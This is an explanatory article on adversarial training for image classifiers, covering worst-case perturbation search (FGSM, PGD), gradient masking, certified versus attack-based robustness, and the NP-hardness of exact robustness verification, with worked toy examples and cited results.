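# Finding worst-case inputs for adversarial training, and why robustness to one attack does not carry over to others

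## What adversarial training promises and what it delivers

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. At each training step, the developer looks for small changes to the training inputs that make the current model fail, then trains the model to give the right answers on the changed inputs. Researchers developed the method mostly on image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list, and the definitions and most of the early measurements come from that work.

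Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the altered inputs *adversarial examples* in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give a wrong label of their choosing. For every network and sample they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. Battista Biggio and colleagues had independently shown that an attacker could evade simpler classifiers in much the same way, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*.

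Later surveys reprint a figure from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes the figure as starting with a photograph of a panda and shifting every pixel value up or down by 0.007, in a pattern computed from the gradients of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google. GoogLeNet labels the result a gibbon. A shift of 0.007 is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

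Goodfellow and his co-authors explained, mostly with arithmetic, how tiny changes to an image can have a large effect on a model. Suppose part of the model multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight of average magnitude $m$ and adds up the results. If every pixel changes by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the total, the total grows by $\epsilon m n$. Because $n$ is in the thousands or more, the total can change a lot even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$.

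Random noise mostly lacks this effect because the effects of its individual changes cancel out. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got about half of them right. Changes found by search, at about a sixteenth of that size, reduced accuracy to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a digit classifier with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one full-size step in the direction the loss gradient points, and the classifier got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong. Training on randomly perturbed digits barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Training on digits altered by FGSM reduced the error to 17.9%. So the benefit comes from the search and depends heavily on how good the search is.

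### The objective

A classifier has parameters $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts. Given an input $x$, it assigns a probability to each label and outputs the most probable one. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ scores these probabilities against the correct label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier assigned to $y$. This loss is 0 when $p = 1$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0.

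The *perturbation set* is the collection of altered versions of $x$ that the attacker may use, and an *attack* is a procedure that searches this set for an input on which the model fails. Most of the literature defines the set by a distance: it contains everything within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If $\delta$ is the list of changes, one per pixel, there are three common ways to measure its size:

- the $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel;
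- the $\ell_2$ distance is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes;
- the $\ell_1$ distance is the sum of the absolute changes.

Different distance measures can rank the same changes to an image in opposite orders. A digit from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. Shifting all of them by 0.25 gives an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.25, an $\ell_2$ distance of 7 and an $\ell_1$ distance of 196. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 on all three. An $\ell_\infty$ set of radius 0.25 therefore includes the uniform shift but not the single-pixel change, while an $\ell_2$ set of radius 2 does the opposite.

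The choice of radius also needs justification, because the label $y$ has to stay correct for every input in the set. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, since an 8-bit image discards them. For MNIST they accepted a much larger radius, because each pixel records little more than ink or no ink. But if an attacker can change each pixel by more than 0.5, they can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can succeed.

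That last observation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who also wrote down the objective that most later work adopted:

$$M_\theta(x,y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\, M_\theta(x,y)$$

In the first line, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes, so $x+\delta$ ranges over the perturbation set of $x$, and $M_\theta(x,y)$ is the highest loss in that set, the loss at the *hardest example*. In the second line, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs and their labels, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. So $\rho(\theta)$ is the average worst-case loss of a classifier with parameters $\theta$, and the $\min$ means that the goal is to find the parameters that minimize this average.

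Mądry and colleagues split the formula into two problems. In the *inner maximization*, the parameters stay fixed and the input varies, as when someone attacks a finished network. In the *outer minimization*, the parameters vary, as when someone trains a network. The two problems can't be separated in practice, because every change to $\theta$ can move the hardest examples, and the search for them has to start again. Mądry and colleagues trace this min-max form to the statistician Abraham Wald. Bai, Luo and colleagues, in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, credit Ruitong Huang and colleagues (2015) with first defining such a problem for this kind of training, and with remarking that everything depends on finding strong adversarial examples.

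The objective is attractive because a small inner maximum for an input guarantees a small loss on *every* member of its perturbation set, including those no attack has tried. With cross-entropy, a loss below $\log 2$, about 0.69, means the correct label has probability above one half, so the classifier must choose it. If the true maximum is below this threshold, no allowed perturbation can cause a misclassification.

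A low average worst-case loss gives a weaker but still useful guarantee. By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs whose worst-case loss reaches $\log 2$ is at most $\rho(\theta)/\log 2$. A classifier with $\rho = 0.07$ would therefore withstand every allowed perturbation on at least roughly 90% of inputs, whatever the attacker's skill or computing power.

For one simple model the developer can collect on this promise in full. Logistic regression separates two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, with a weighted sum $w^\top x + b$ and the loss $\zeta(-y(w^\top x + b))$, where $\zeta(z) = \log(1+e^z)$. The most damaging $\ell_\infty$ change moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ against the correct answer, which shifts the sum by $\epsilon$ times the total absolute weight, $\|w\|_1$. The inner maximum then has a closed form:

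$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \zeta\big(-y(w^\top (x+\delta) + b)\big) = \zeta\big(\epsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x + b)\big)$$

For binary logistic regression, FGSM finds the exact worst-case input, so training can minimise the true worst-case loss directly, without a search. Goodfellow and colleagues, who worked out this case, tested a model that had been trained without this defence to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on unaltered images to 99% under FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.25$, and no other attack of that size could have raised it further.

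### A search in place of the maximum

Deep networks have no such formula. Szegedy and colleagues called finding the exact closest misclassified image a hard problem in general, and used an approximation. Adversarial training also approximates, by replacing the maximum with the output of some attack $A$ and training on that output.

Whatever $A$ returns is a member of the perturbation set, so its loss can't exceed the highest loss in the set:

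$$L(\theta, A(x), y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Averaging both sides gives $\rho_A(\theta) \le \rho(\theta)$, where $\rho_A$ is the loss that training lowers. As Brau and colleagues put it, adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. This gives no guarantee, because the worst-case loss can stay high while a lower bound on it falls. Minimising an upper bound would limit the worst-case loss, which can't exceed that bound.

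During training, $\rho_A$ might fall for either of two reasons. The network may have become more robust, so that the hardest examples are less hard, or the parameters may have moved to a place where $A$ no longer finds the hard examples that are still there. The training loss looks the same in both cases, and the outer minimization can lead to either. The second case does occur. Mądry and colleagues report that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large $\epsilon$ showed no robustness against an attack that takes many small steps. The drop from 89.4% to 17.9% above was measured with FGSM, so it shows a real improvement against that attack but not necessarily against others.

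The same inequality applies to testing. Testing aims to measure *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly both unperturbed and under every perturbation in the set. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that input, but a failed attack may have missed a perturbation that would have worked. Accuracy under attack counts these misses as correct classifications, so it is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

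Mądry and colleagues showed that a network's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ran different attacks on it within the same perturbation set. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, but only 56.1% under FGSM. Under projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, it scored 50.0% with seven steps, the number used in training, and 45.8% with twenty. Testing only with FGSM would therefore have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points. The true figure could be lower than 45.8%, which is only the lowest accuracy these attacks reached.

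The same authors wrote of earlier attacks and defences that "we can never be certain that a given attack finds the 'most adversarial' example". Based on experiments that restarted PGD many times, they argued that PGD comes close enough for practical purposes, but conceded that rare points with much higher loss might exist. Their assumption is reasonable, but it replaces the guarantee with an empirical claim about one search method.

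A limit from below requires a proof that no member of the perturbation set changes the answer. Accuracy counted only over correctly classified inputs with such a proof is *certified* accuracy, and it errs in the opposite direction. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out that a proof method with loose bounds will fail to certify inputs that are in fact robust, so the score depends on the method as well as on the model. Robust accuracy lies between the two figures:

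$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

The interval between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be wide. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports both for a CIFAR-10 network whose design limits how fast its output can change, so proving its robustness takes little computation. The attacks came from AutoAttack, a standard test suite. Without an attack, the network's accuracy was 81.1%.

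| $\ell_2$ radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 points |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 points |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 points |

At the largest radius, more than a fifth of the test images have neither a proof nor a counterexample. The table doesn't show how many of them have an adversarial perturbation that AutoAttack missed and how many are safe but the proof method can't show it. The interval can be much narrower for a network trained to suit a particular proof method. The same paper lists one such network with 35.3% certified accuracy and 35.4% accuracy under attack at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, so its robust accuracy is known almost exactly. But that network classifies only 48.9% of unaltered images correctly.

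### Inside the perturbation set and outside it

Adversarial training is designed for perturbations that the developer specified in advance, but a real attacker is not limited to those. An adversarially trained model can therefore fail either because the search during training missed a harder example inside the perturbation set or because the attacker uses a perturbation outside it.

Solving the inner maximization perfectly would close the gap inside $\mathcal{S}$ but leave the model's behaviour outside it unconstrained. Bai and colleagues note that adversarial training fixes the distance and the radius beforehand, and that attackers can get around the resulting models with another distance or a larger radius, yet they write that the key is to solve the inner problem properly. For a fixed $\mathcal{S}$, that can't be the whole answer. Closing the gap outside $\mathcal{S}$ requires changing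 $\mathcal{S}$ or finding some reason to expect robustness to extend beyond it.

A larger network related to the one in the table has a certified accuracy of 42.5% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 108/255, which means it is proven that no attack within that radius can push its accuracy any lower on those test images. Yet when AutoAttack could change every colour value by up to 8/255, the network's accuracy fell to 21.0%. The proofs are still valid, because shifting all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.74, roughly four times the certified radius. The network's designers were aiming for $\ell_2$ robustness and never claimed that their certificates covered changes that large.

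When a new attack breaks a model that seemed robust, the first thing to check is the distance between the adversarial input and the original. If that distance is within the radius used in training, the training search missed the input, and a stronger search might have found it. If the distance is larger, even an exact inner maximization would not have found it.

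## Searching for the hardest example with gradients

Checking every image in a perturbation set is impossible. Even if each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image could take only two values, there would be more than $10^{900}$ combinations. Most attacks use gradients to narrow the search. In training, gradients measure how the loss changes when each parameter changes slightly. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes how the loss changes when each pixel value changes slightly. This gives a list of slopes, one per pixel value, written $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$.

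### FGSM and PGD

Close to the original image, the loss is roughly linear in the change $\delta$:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + g^\top \delta$$

If each pixel can change by at most $\epsilon$, the right-hand side is largest when every pixel moves the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its slope. FGSM makes exactly this move:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(g)$$

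Here $\mathrm{sgn}$ is $+1$ for a positive slope, $-1$ for a negative slope and $0$ for a slope of zero. The attack needs only one gradient computation, but it relies on the slopes at $x$ still being accurate at a distance of $\epsilon$, and in a deep network they often aren't.

PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the slopes after each one. With an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation set, it works like this:

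1. Start at the original image or at a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every pixel by a step size $\alpha$ in the direction of its slope.
3. If a pixel is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, move it back to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

As a formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection in step 3:

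$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The name includes "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. For the $\ell_2$ distance, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs. For $\ell_1$, *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a step that changes only the pixels with the steepest slopes. FGSM and PGD are still the usual ways to produce training perturbations, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026).

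### A network with one input

A made-up network with a single input is enough to show how both attacks can fail. Let $d$ be the change to the input, anywhere from $-1$ to $1$. Let the margin $m$ be the score of the correct label minus the score of the wrong one, so that the network errs when $m$ is negative:

$$m(d) = 1 - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d+0.2) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-d-0.6)$$

$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, a standard building block of neural networks, equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and $0$ otherwise. The formula gives three regions:

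| Starting point | Margin in this region | Where small gradient steps end |
|---|---|---|
| $-1$ to $-0.6$ | climbs from $-0.6$ to $1$ | $d=-1$, where $m=-0.6$ (an error) |
| $-0.6$ to $-0.2$ | flat at $1$ | where they started |
| $-0.2$ to $1$ | falls from $1$ to $0.4$ | $d=1$, where $m=0.4$ |

With no change to the input, $d=0$ and the margin $m$ is 0.9. The margin falls as $d$ increases, so FGSM jumps to $d=1$ and reaches a margin of 0.4. PGD started at $d=0$ also ends at $d=1$, and extra steps don't help. A developer who ran both attacks would count this input as robust, although every $d$ below $-0.85$ causes an error.

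If PGD starts at a random point chosen uniformly from the allowed range and takes small steps, it succeeds with probability 0.2, stalls on the flat part with probability 0.2 and moves in the wrong direction with probability 0.6. Ten independent restarts all fail with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11. It takes 21 restarts to bring that probability below 1%.

### Steps, step size, restarts and loss

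Each PGD step requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, so computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *A²*, timed PGD on a large CIFAR-10 network at 20 seconds with one step, 147 with ten and 288 with twenty. Adversarial training repeats these steps for every batch of images.

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) measured how much the extra steps improve robustness. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with different numbers of PGD steps and tested each one with the same, much stronger combination of attacks at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255.

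| PGD steps in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the strong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.31% | 33.48% |
| 2 | 87.84% | 47.75% |
| 4 | 87.98% | 47.91% |
| 8 | 86.32% | 50.05% |
| 10 | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| 16 | 85.90% | 51.31% |

Going from 8 steps to 16 doubles the computation needed for the search and adds 1.3 percentage points. The half point gained between 10 and 16 steps is only about twice the variation Gowal and colleagues saw between repeated 10-step runs.

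Testing happens once per network, so testers can run many more steps, and the usual advice is at least 1,000. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that most of those steps are often wasted. On twelve defended networks, PGD typically needed about three steps when it succeeded. When it failed, it often cycled between the same few points at the edge of the perturbation set. PGD with a fixed step size depends only on its current position, so once it returns to an earlier point it will repeat the same route forever. On one network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, stopping at the first repeat cut the number of steps from 29.4 million to 2.6 million without changing the measured accuracy of 59.27%. But on two other networks PGD rarely cycled, and stopping early cut the steps by less than 2%.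 Some images also need thousands of steps before the network misclassifies them.

PGD's step size matters because its steps together must be able to cross the perturbation set. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) investigated why ten-step PGD had been weaker than FGSM on cybersecurity data, and found that the steps were too small. With a radius of 0.30, ten steps of 0.01 can move a value by at most 0.10, while FGSM moves it the full 0.30. PGD caught up with FGSM and then overtook it once the step size reached 0.05. The same arithmetic applies to images, although the paper treats the problem as peculiar to normalised tabular data.

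Restarts multiply the computation again, and how much they strengthen the attack varies. On the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained, 40-step PGD with one random start left accuracy at 93.2%. Twenty starts lowered it to 90.4%. Twenty starts of 100 steps each lowered it to 89.3%, but required fifty times as many gradient computations as the first attack. On seven CIFAR networks, Doldo and colleagues found that restarting PGD after each cycle changed accuracy by only about a third of a percentage point at most. During training, Mądry and colleagues used a single random start because each image gets a new one every time it comes up.

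The attacker also has to choose which loss to climb. Cross-entropy is the default, but an attacker wants an error, and a higher cross-entropy isn't always closer to one. Suppose the correct label has probability 0.4 and three wrong labels have 0.2 each. The cross-entropy is 0.92, and the classifier is still right. If the correct label has probability 0.49 and a single wrong label has 0.51, the cross-entropy is only 0.71, and the classifier is wrong. The *margin loss* tracks errors directly. If $z_i$ is the network's score for label $i$, before it converts the scores to probabilities, the margin loss is

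$$\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$$

This is positive exactly when a wrong label has the highest score.

The margin loss also works better on very confident networks. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 doesn't change its answers, but it can make the gradient of the cross-entropy so small that it rounds to zero, and PGD then stops moving. The gradient of the margin loss becomes 1,000 times larger and keeps the same signs.

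Neither loss is always better for attacking, so a careful tester would run both. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, 30 steps on a margin-type loss left accuracy at 46.8%, one point higher than 20 steps on cross-entropy did. On four later networks, Xu and colleagues found that the margin-type attack lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 3.8 points more than 20-step PGD did.

Training on examples found with the margin loss can produce a less robust network than training on examples found with cross-entropy. Gowal and colleagues trained one network each way. Under a 40-step PGD attack, the margin-loss network had slightly higher accuracy, at 54.7% against 53.9%. Under the stronger combination of attacks, it had lower accuracy, at 48.8% against 50.8%.

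### What 100,000 restarts found

A trained network might be much easier to search than the one-input example. Mądry and colleagues tested this on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five MNIST digits and five CIFAR-10 photographs, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. For each image and network, the final losses fell within a narrow range, with no extreme outliers. They were much lower for the adversarially trained networks.

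The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to each other. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle, as one would expect between separate peaks. Some adversarial perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, a direction in which the linear approximation behind FGSM would predict a lower loss.

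Mądry and colleagues concluded that the inner maximization has many local maxima with almost equal loss, so it hardly matters which one PGD reaches. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss with respect to the input would find significantly better maxima than PGD. If so, a network trained to resist PGD should resist all such *first-order* attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where a system only has to be secure against attackers with limited computing time.

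The argument's main weakness is still that isolated higher maxima might exist, as they conceded, because the experiments suggest only that such maxima are hard to reach with first-order methods. If none of 100,000 independent runs reaches a much higher loss, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3 in 100,000 random starts lead to such a maximum. This limits how often PGD would find a higher maximum, but not how high that maximum could be.

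The conjecture about loss values also doesn't settle how many errors an attacker can cause. The margin-type attack that beat PGD by 2.3 to 3.8 points is itself a first-order attack, so resisting PGD on cross-entropy did not fully protect those networks against first-order attacks. Doldo and colleagues compared PGD with a larger ensemble of attacks and found that PGD often came close, but that the gap varied with the network and the data. It was within one point on all but one of the ImageNet networks, but reached almost 3 points on CIFAR-10 and almost 7 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

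### How a hidden error can survive every restart

A larger version of the one-input network shows that tightly clustered results are compatible with a much worse hidden maximum. Take 100 inputs, each with its own change $d_i$ between $-1$ and $1$, and let the network's margin be the average of the individual margins:

$$\bar m(d_1,\dots,d_{100}) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} m(d_i)$$

The true worst case sets every $d_i$ to $-1$, which gives an average margin of $-0.6$ and a clear error. PGD moves each input according to its own slope, so from a random start each one independently ends at a margin of $-0.6$, $1$ or $0.4$, with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The expected result is

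$$0.2\times(-0.6) + 0.2\times 1 + 0.6\times 0.4 = 0.32$$

The standard deviation is about 0.52 for one input and 0.052 for the average of 100. A run causes an error only if the average falls below zero, which is about six standard deviations below its expected value. The chance is well under one in a hundred million per run, so even 100,000 restarts would almost certainly all fail.

A plot of those 100,000 results would show a narrow peak around 0.32 and no outliers. The end points would also be far apart, since each run would leave a different set of inputs at $-1$. Mądry and colleagues observed the same pattern, but in this network the search misses the worst case by a wide margin.

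Clustering alone is weak evidence that PGD has come close to the true maximum, because when a search can go wrong separately in many parts of the input, its failures average out and the results cluster. This example doesn't prove that real image networks have such hidden maxima, since it averages 100 unrelated parts and real networks combine pixels in complicated ways.

### Stronger and learned searches

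Several newer methods try to make better use of each gradient. One of them, Auto-PGD, divides its steps into an exploration phase and an exploitation phase and adjusts the step size as it runs, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). It also adds momentum, which carries part of the previous movement into the next step. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* uses Auto-PGD instead of fixed-step PGD for the inner maximization.

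Auto-PGD may not always be stronger. When Doldo and colleagues compared it with fixed-step PGD on seven CIFAR networks, accuracy was lower under fixed-step PGD on five of them, by about 11 points in three cases. Gaps that large are surprising for two attacks that try to maximize the same loss. They ran Auto-PGD without tuning it, so the difference may come more from the implementation or settings than from the method.

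Xu and colleagues went further and trained the attacker. At each step, their method, A², uses the current gradient to choose a move and a step size. The possible moves include a sign step, a step with momentum, random noise and staying put. Adversarial training alternates between updating the attacker and updating the network. On four defended networks, 20 steps of A² reduced accuracy by 0.04 to 0.15 points more than 100 steps of PGD did.

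That result is useful mainly because A² needs about a fifth of the computation. The accuracy gain is tiny, as expected under the first-order conjecture, since A² also follows gradients. Training against A² helped more, raising accuracy under the AutoAttack suite from 47.04% to 48.36%, though accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.30% to 84.54%.

Other methods save steps by reusing earlier perturbations. For example, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) adversarially trains a method for analysing a language model. The adversary keeps its perturbations from one batch to the next and takes just three optimization steps per batch.

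The paper calls this shortcut efficient but "not principled", because training might trap the adversary at a local maximum and make its loss useless as a measure. The researchers therefore restart the adversary on every batch during evaluation and give it more steps. The same precaution makes sense for any attack that develops alongside the model it attacks.

### Gradient masking

All of these searches rely on gradients to lead them toward damaging inputs. On the flat part of the one-input network, between $-0.6$ and $-0.2$, the gradient is zero. If PGD starts there, it stays at a margin of 1 no matter how many steps it takes, even though there are errors below $-0.85$. This is an example of *gradient masking*, in which flat or misleading gradients cause gradient attacks to fail although damaging inputs exist.

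Adversarial training can produce masking by itself. Suppose a developer trains the one-input network against FGSM, always starting from $d=0$. The attack ends at $d=1$, where the term $0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d+0.2)$ lowers the margin to 0.4. Training can raise that margin by shrinking the coefficient 0.5. If the coefficient reaches zero, the network becomes

$$m(d) = 1 - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-d-0.6)$$

The network is now flat at $d=0$, so neither FGSM nor PGD moves from there. The worst-case margin is still $-0.6$, even though the margin under attack has risen from 0.4 to 1, which looks like a large gain in robustness. An attack from a random start still succeeds with probability 0.2, but otherwise it now stalls.

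Trained networks show the same effect in milder forms. Gowal and colleagues warn that training with fewer than seven PGD steps often causes masking unless the developer takes special care. They also found masking with MART, a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently. One large network trained with MART scored 71.08% under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under their stronger attacks.

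Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*. They trained image classifiers by trial and error, rewarding the network when it guessed the right label. Under a 250-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network kept 5.0% accuracy and the reward-trained one kept 55.8%. The attack was strong, with an $\ell_2$ radius of 7, enough to shift every colour value in the image by about 32/255.

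The gradients explain the difference. On the ordinary network, successive PGD steps pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). On the reward-trained network, the similarity was about $-0.2$, so each step partly undid the one before. Its gradients were also about six times smaller.

However, there were still images that fooled the reward-trained network. When Zou and colleagues tested it on adversarial images made with PGD for an ordinary network, its accuracy fell to 8.3%. Under Square Attack, which changes random square patches and uses no gradients, accuracy was 12.0% for the reward-trained network and 11.6% for the ordinary one. Square Attack used a different perturbation set from PGD, so these two figures can't be compared with the 55.8%. The researchers say that reward training disrupts the search without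 removing the adversarial regions.

Combining reward training with adversarial training gave better results. The combined network kept 32.4% accuracy under Square Attack, against 19.6% for adversarial training alone, and it also did better on images made to fool an ordinary network. Neither test relies on the network's own gradients, so masking can't easily account for the whole improvement. But reward training ran for 2,000 passes through the data and ordinary training for 100, so some of the gain may come from the longer training.

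## How far the search can be from the true worst case

The one-input network above defeats both FGSM and PGD started at $d=0$, yet four evaluations solve it exactly. Its margin consists of straight segments that meet where a ReLU switches on or off, at $d=-0.6$ and $d=-0.2$. A straight segment is lowest at one of its ends, so the worst case must be at one of these breakpoints or at an end of the allowed range:

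$$m(-1)=-0.6,\qquad m(-0.6)=1,\qquad m(-0.2)=1,\qquad m(1)=0.4$$

The lowest value is $-0.6$, so an error exists and no allowed change produces a worse one.

Larger ReLU networks have the same structure. Once you fix which units are on and off, every layer only multiplies and adds, so the network's scores are linear functions of its input. The inputs that share an on-off pattern form a region with flat sides, and linear programming can quickly find the lowest margin in that region. But there can be too many regions to search, because $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ patterns. The one-input network has two units and only three patterns that occur, but a network with 300 units could have about $2\times 10^{90}$.

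This count can exaggerate the difficulty. The 100-input network from the previous section has 200 units, and $3^{100}$ patterns occur in it, or about $5\times10^{47}$. You can still find its minimum with only 400 evaluations, because each input affects only its own term in the average, so you can minimise the terms one at a time. A problem that PGD fails to solve can therefore be easy for anyone who knows how the network is built. This shortcut doesn't work for trained networks, because they mix their inputs in every layer.

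### "There exists" and "for all"

Complexity theory asks whether any shortcut could work for every ReLU network. Write $B(x)$ for the perturbation set of $x$ and $f$ for the classifier. The attacker wants to know whether

$$\exists\, x' \in B(x):\; f(x') \neq f(x)$$

where $\exists$ means "there exists". Finding such an $x'$ may take a long time, but checking one takes a single run of the network. Problems whose "yes" answers come with evidence that is quick to check make up the class NP. The hardest of them are *NP-complete*, which means that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. "Fast" here means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

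*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input and output that meet given linear constraints. Its proof had gaps. For example, one component meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 also accepts 0.5. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proved that the attacker's question above is also NP-complete.

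The proofs start from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. The idea is to build a classifier whose adversarial examples are solutions of the formula. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a version that is easy to follow:

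1. Each variable $a$ gets one input $z_a$. A value above ½ stands for true and a value below ½ for false.
2. The network computes a score for "$a$", which is $2(z_a-\tfrac12)$ cut off at 0 and 1, and a score for "not $a$", which is $2(\tfrac12-z_a)$ cut off in the same way. Each takes two ReLUs.
3. For each clause, the network adds the scores of its three parts and cuts the sum off at 1.
4. The output $M$ is the sum over all $k$ clauses.

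$M$ can reach $k$ if some assignment satisfies the whole formula, and otherwise it never exceeds $k-1$. Inputs between 0 and 1 don't help the attacker, because rounding them never lowers $M$. For example, with $z_a=0.8$, $z_b=0.9$ and $z_c=0.5$, the clause "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$" scores 0.6, and rounding $z_a$ up to 1 raises the score to 1.

The classifier outputs "solved" when $M$ is above $k-\tfrac12$ and "unsolved" otherwise. In Marro and Lombardi's proof, the attacker starts from the point where every input is ½ and can change each input by up to ½. At the starting point $M=0$, so the classifier outputs "unsolved". An adversarial example exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so an exact attack that was fast on every ReLU network would also solve 3SAT fast.

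Someone who wants to prove robustness faces the opposite question, with $\forall$ for "for all":

$$\forall\, x' \in B(x):\; f(x') = f(x)$$

Deciding whether a network is robust to every allowed perturbation of an input is *coNP-complete*. If the answer is "no", an adversarial example proves it and can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a kind of evidence for "yes" that is always short.

A developer has to combine the two, because training looks for parameters that survive every perturbation:

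$$\exists\, \theta \in \Theta\;\; \forall\, x' \in B(x):\; f_\theta(x') = f_\theta(x)$$

Here $\Theta$ is the set of parameters the developer may use. Marro and Lombardi proved that this problem is complete for the complexity class $\Sigma_2^P$, even when the network has to be robust at only one input. A machine that could instantly answer any NP question could also check whether a given network is robust at $x$, but the developer would still have to search through the possible parameters. Theorists conjecture that no fast method exists even with such a machine.

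The theorem needs the restriction to $\Theta$ because without it the problem would be trivial, since a network with all its weights set to zero gives every image the same label and is perfectly robust. In the proof, the adjustable parameters are all 0 or 1 and represent the formula's "there exists" variables. The theorem also assumes inputs of fixed precision. When parameters can be any real numbers within given intervals, the problems change complexity class again. Wurm shows that deciding whether some combination of parameters and input gives a forbidden output is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This happens even in networks without ReLUs, because unknown parameters multiply unknown values from the previous layer.

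### What this means for trained networks

These are all worst-case results. Marro and Lombardi say that they chose networks to suit the proof without considering how likely such networks are to arise naturally. Nobody has shown that training on photographs produces networks that resemble an encoded 3SAT formula. Katz and colleagues found that their solver could often skip many of the ReLUs, which shrank the search by a factor of ten or more.

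But the hard cases aren't isolated. Wurm describes a result by Soltanalian, who added a little random noise to every weight and bias and found that exact verification still can't be fast on average, under a standard assumption about NP. Someone can also plant a hard case on purpose, as cryptographers have done with backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

NP-hardness also doesn't imply that gradient attacks do badly. The exact worst case could be intractable to compute even if PGD gets within 1% of it on every network anyone trains, so the only way to know the size of the gap is to measure it.

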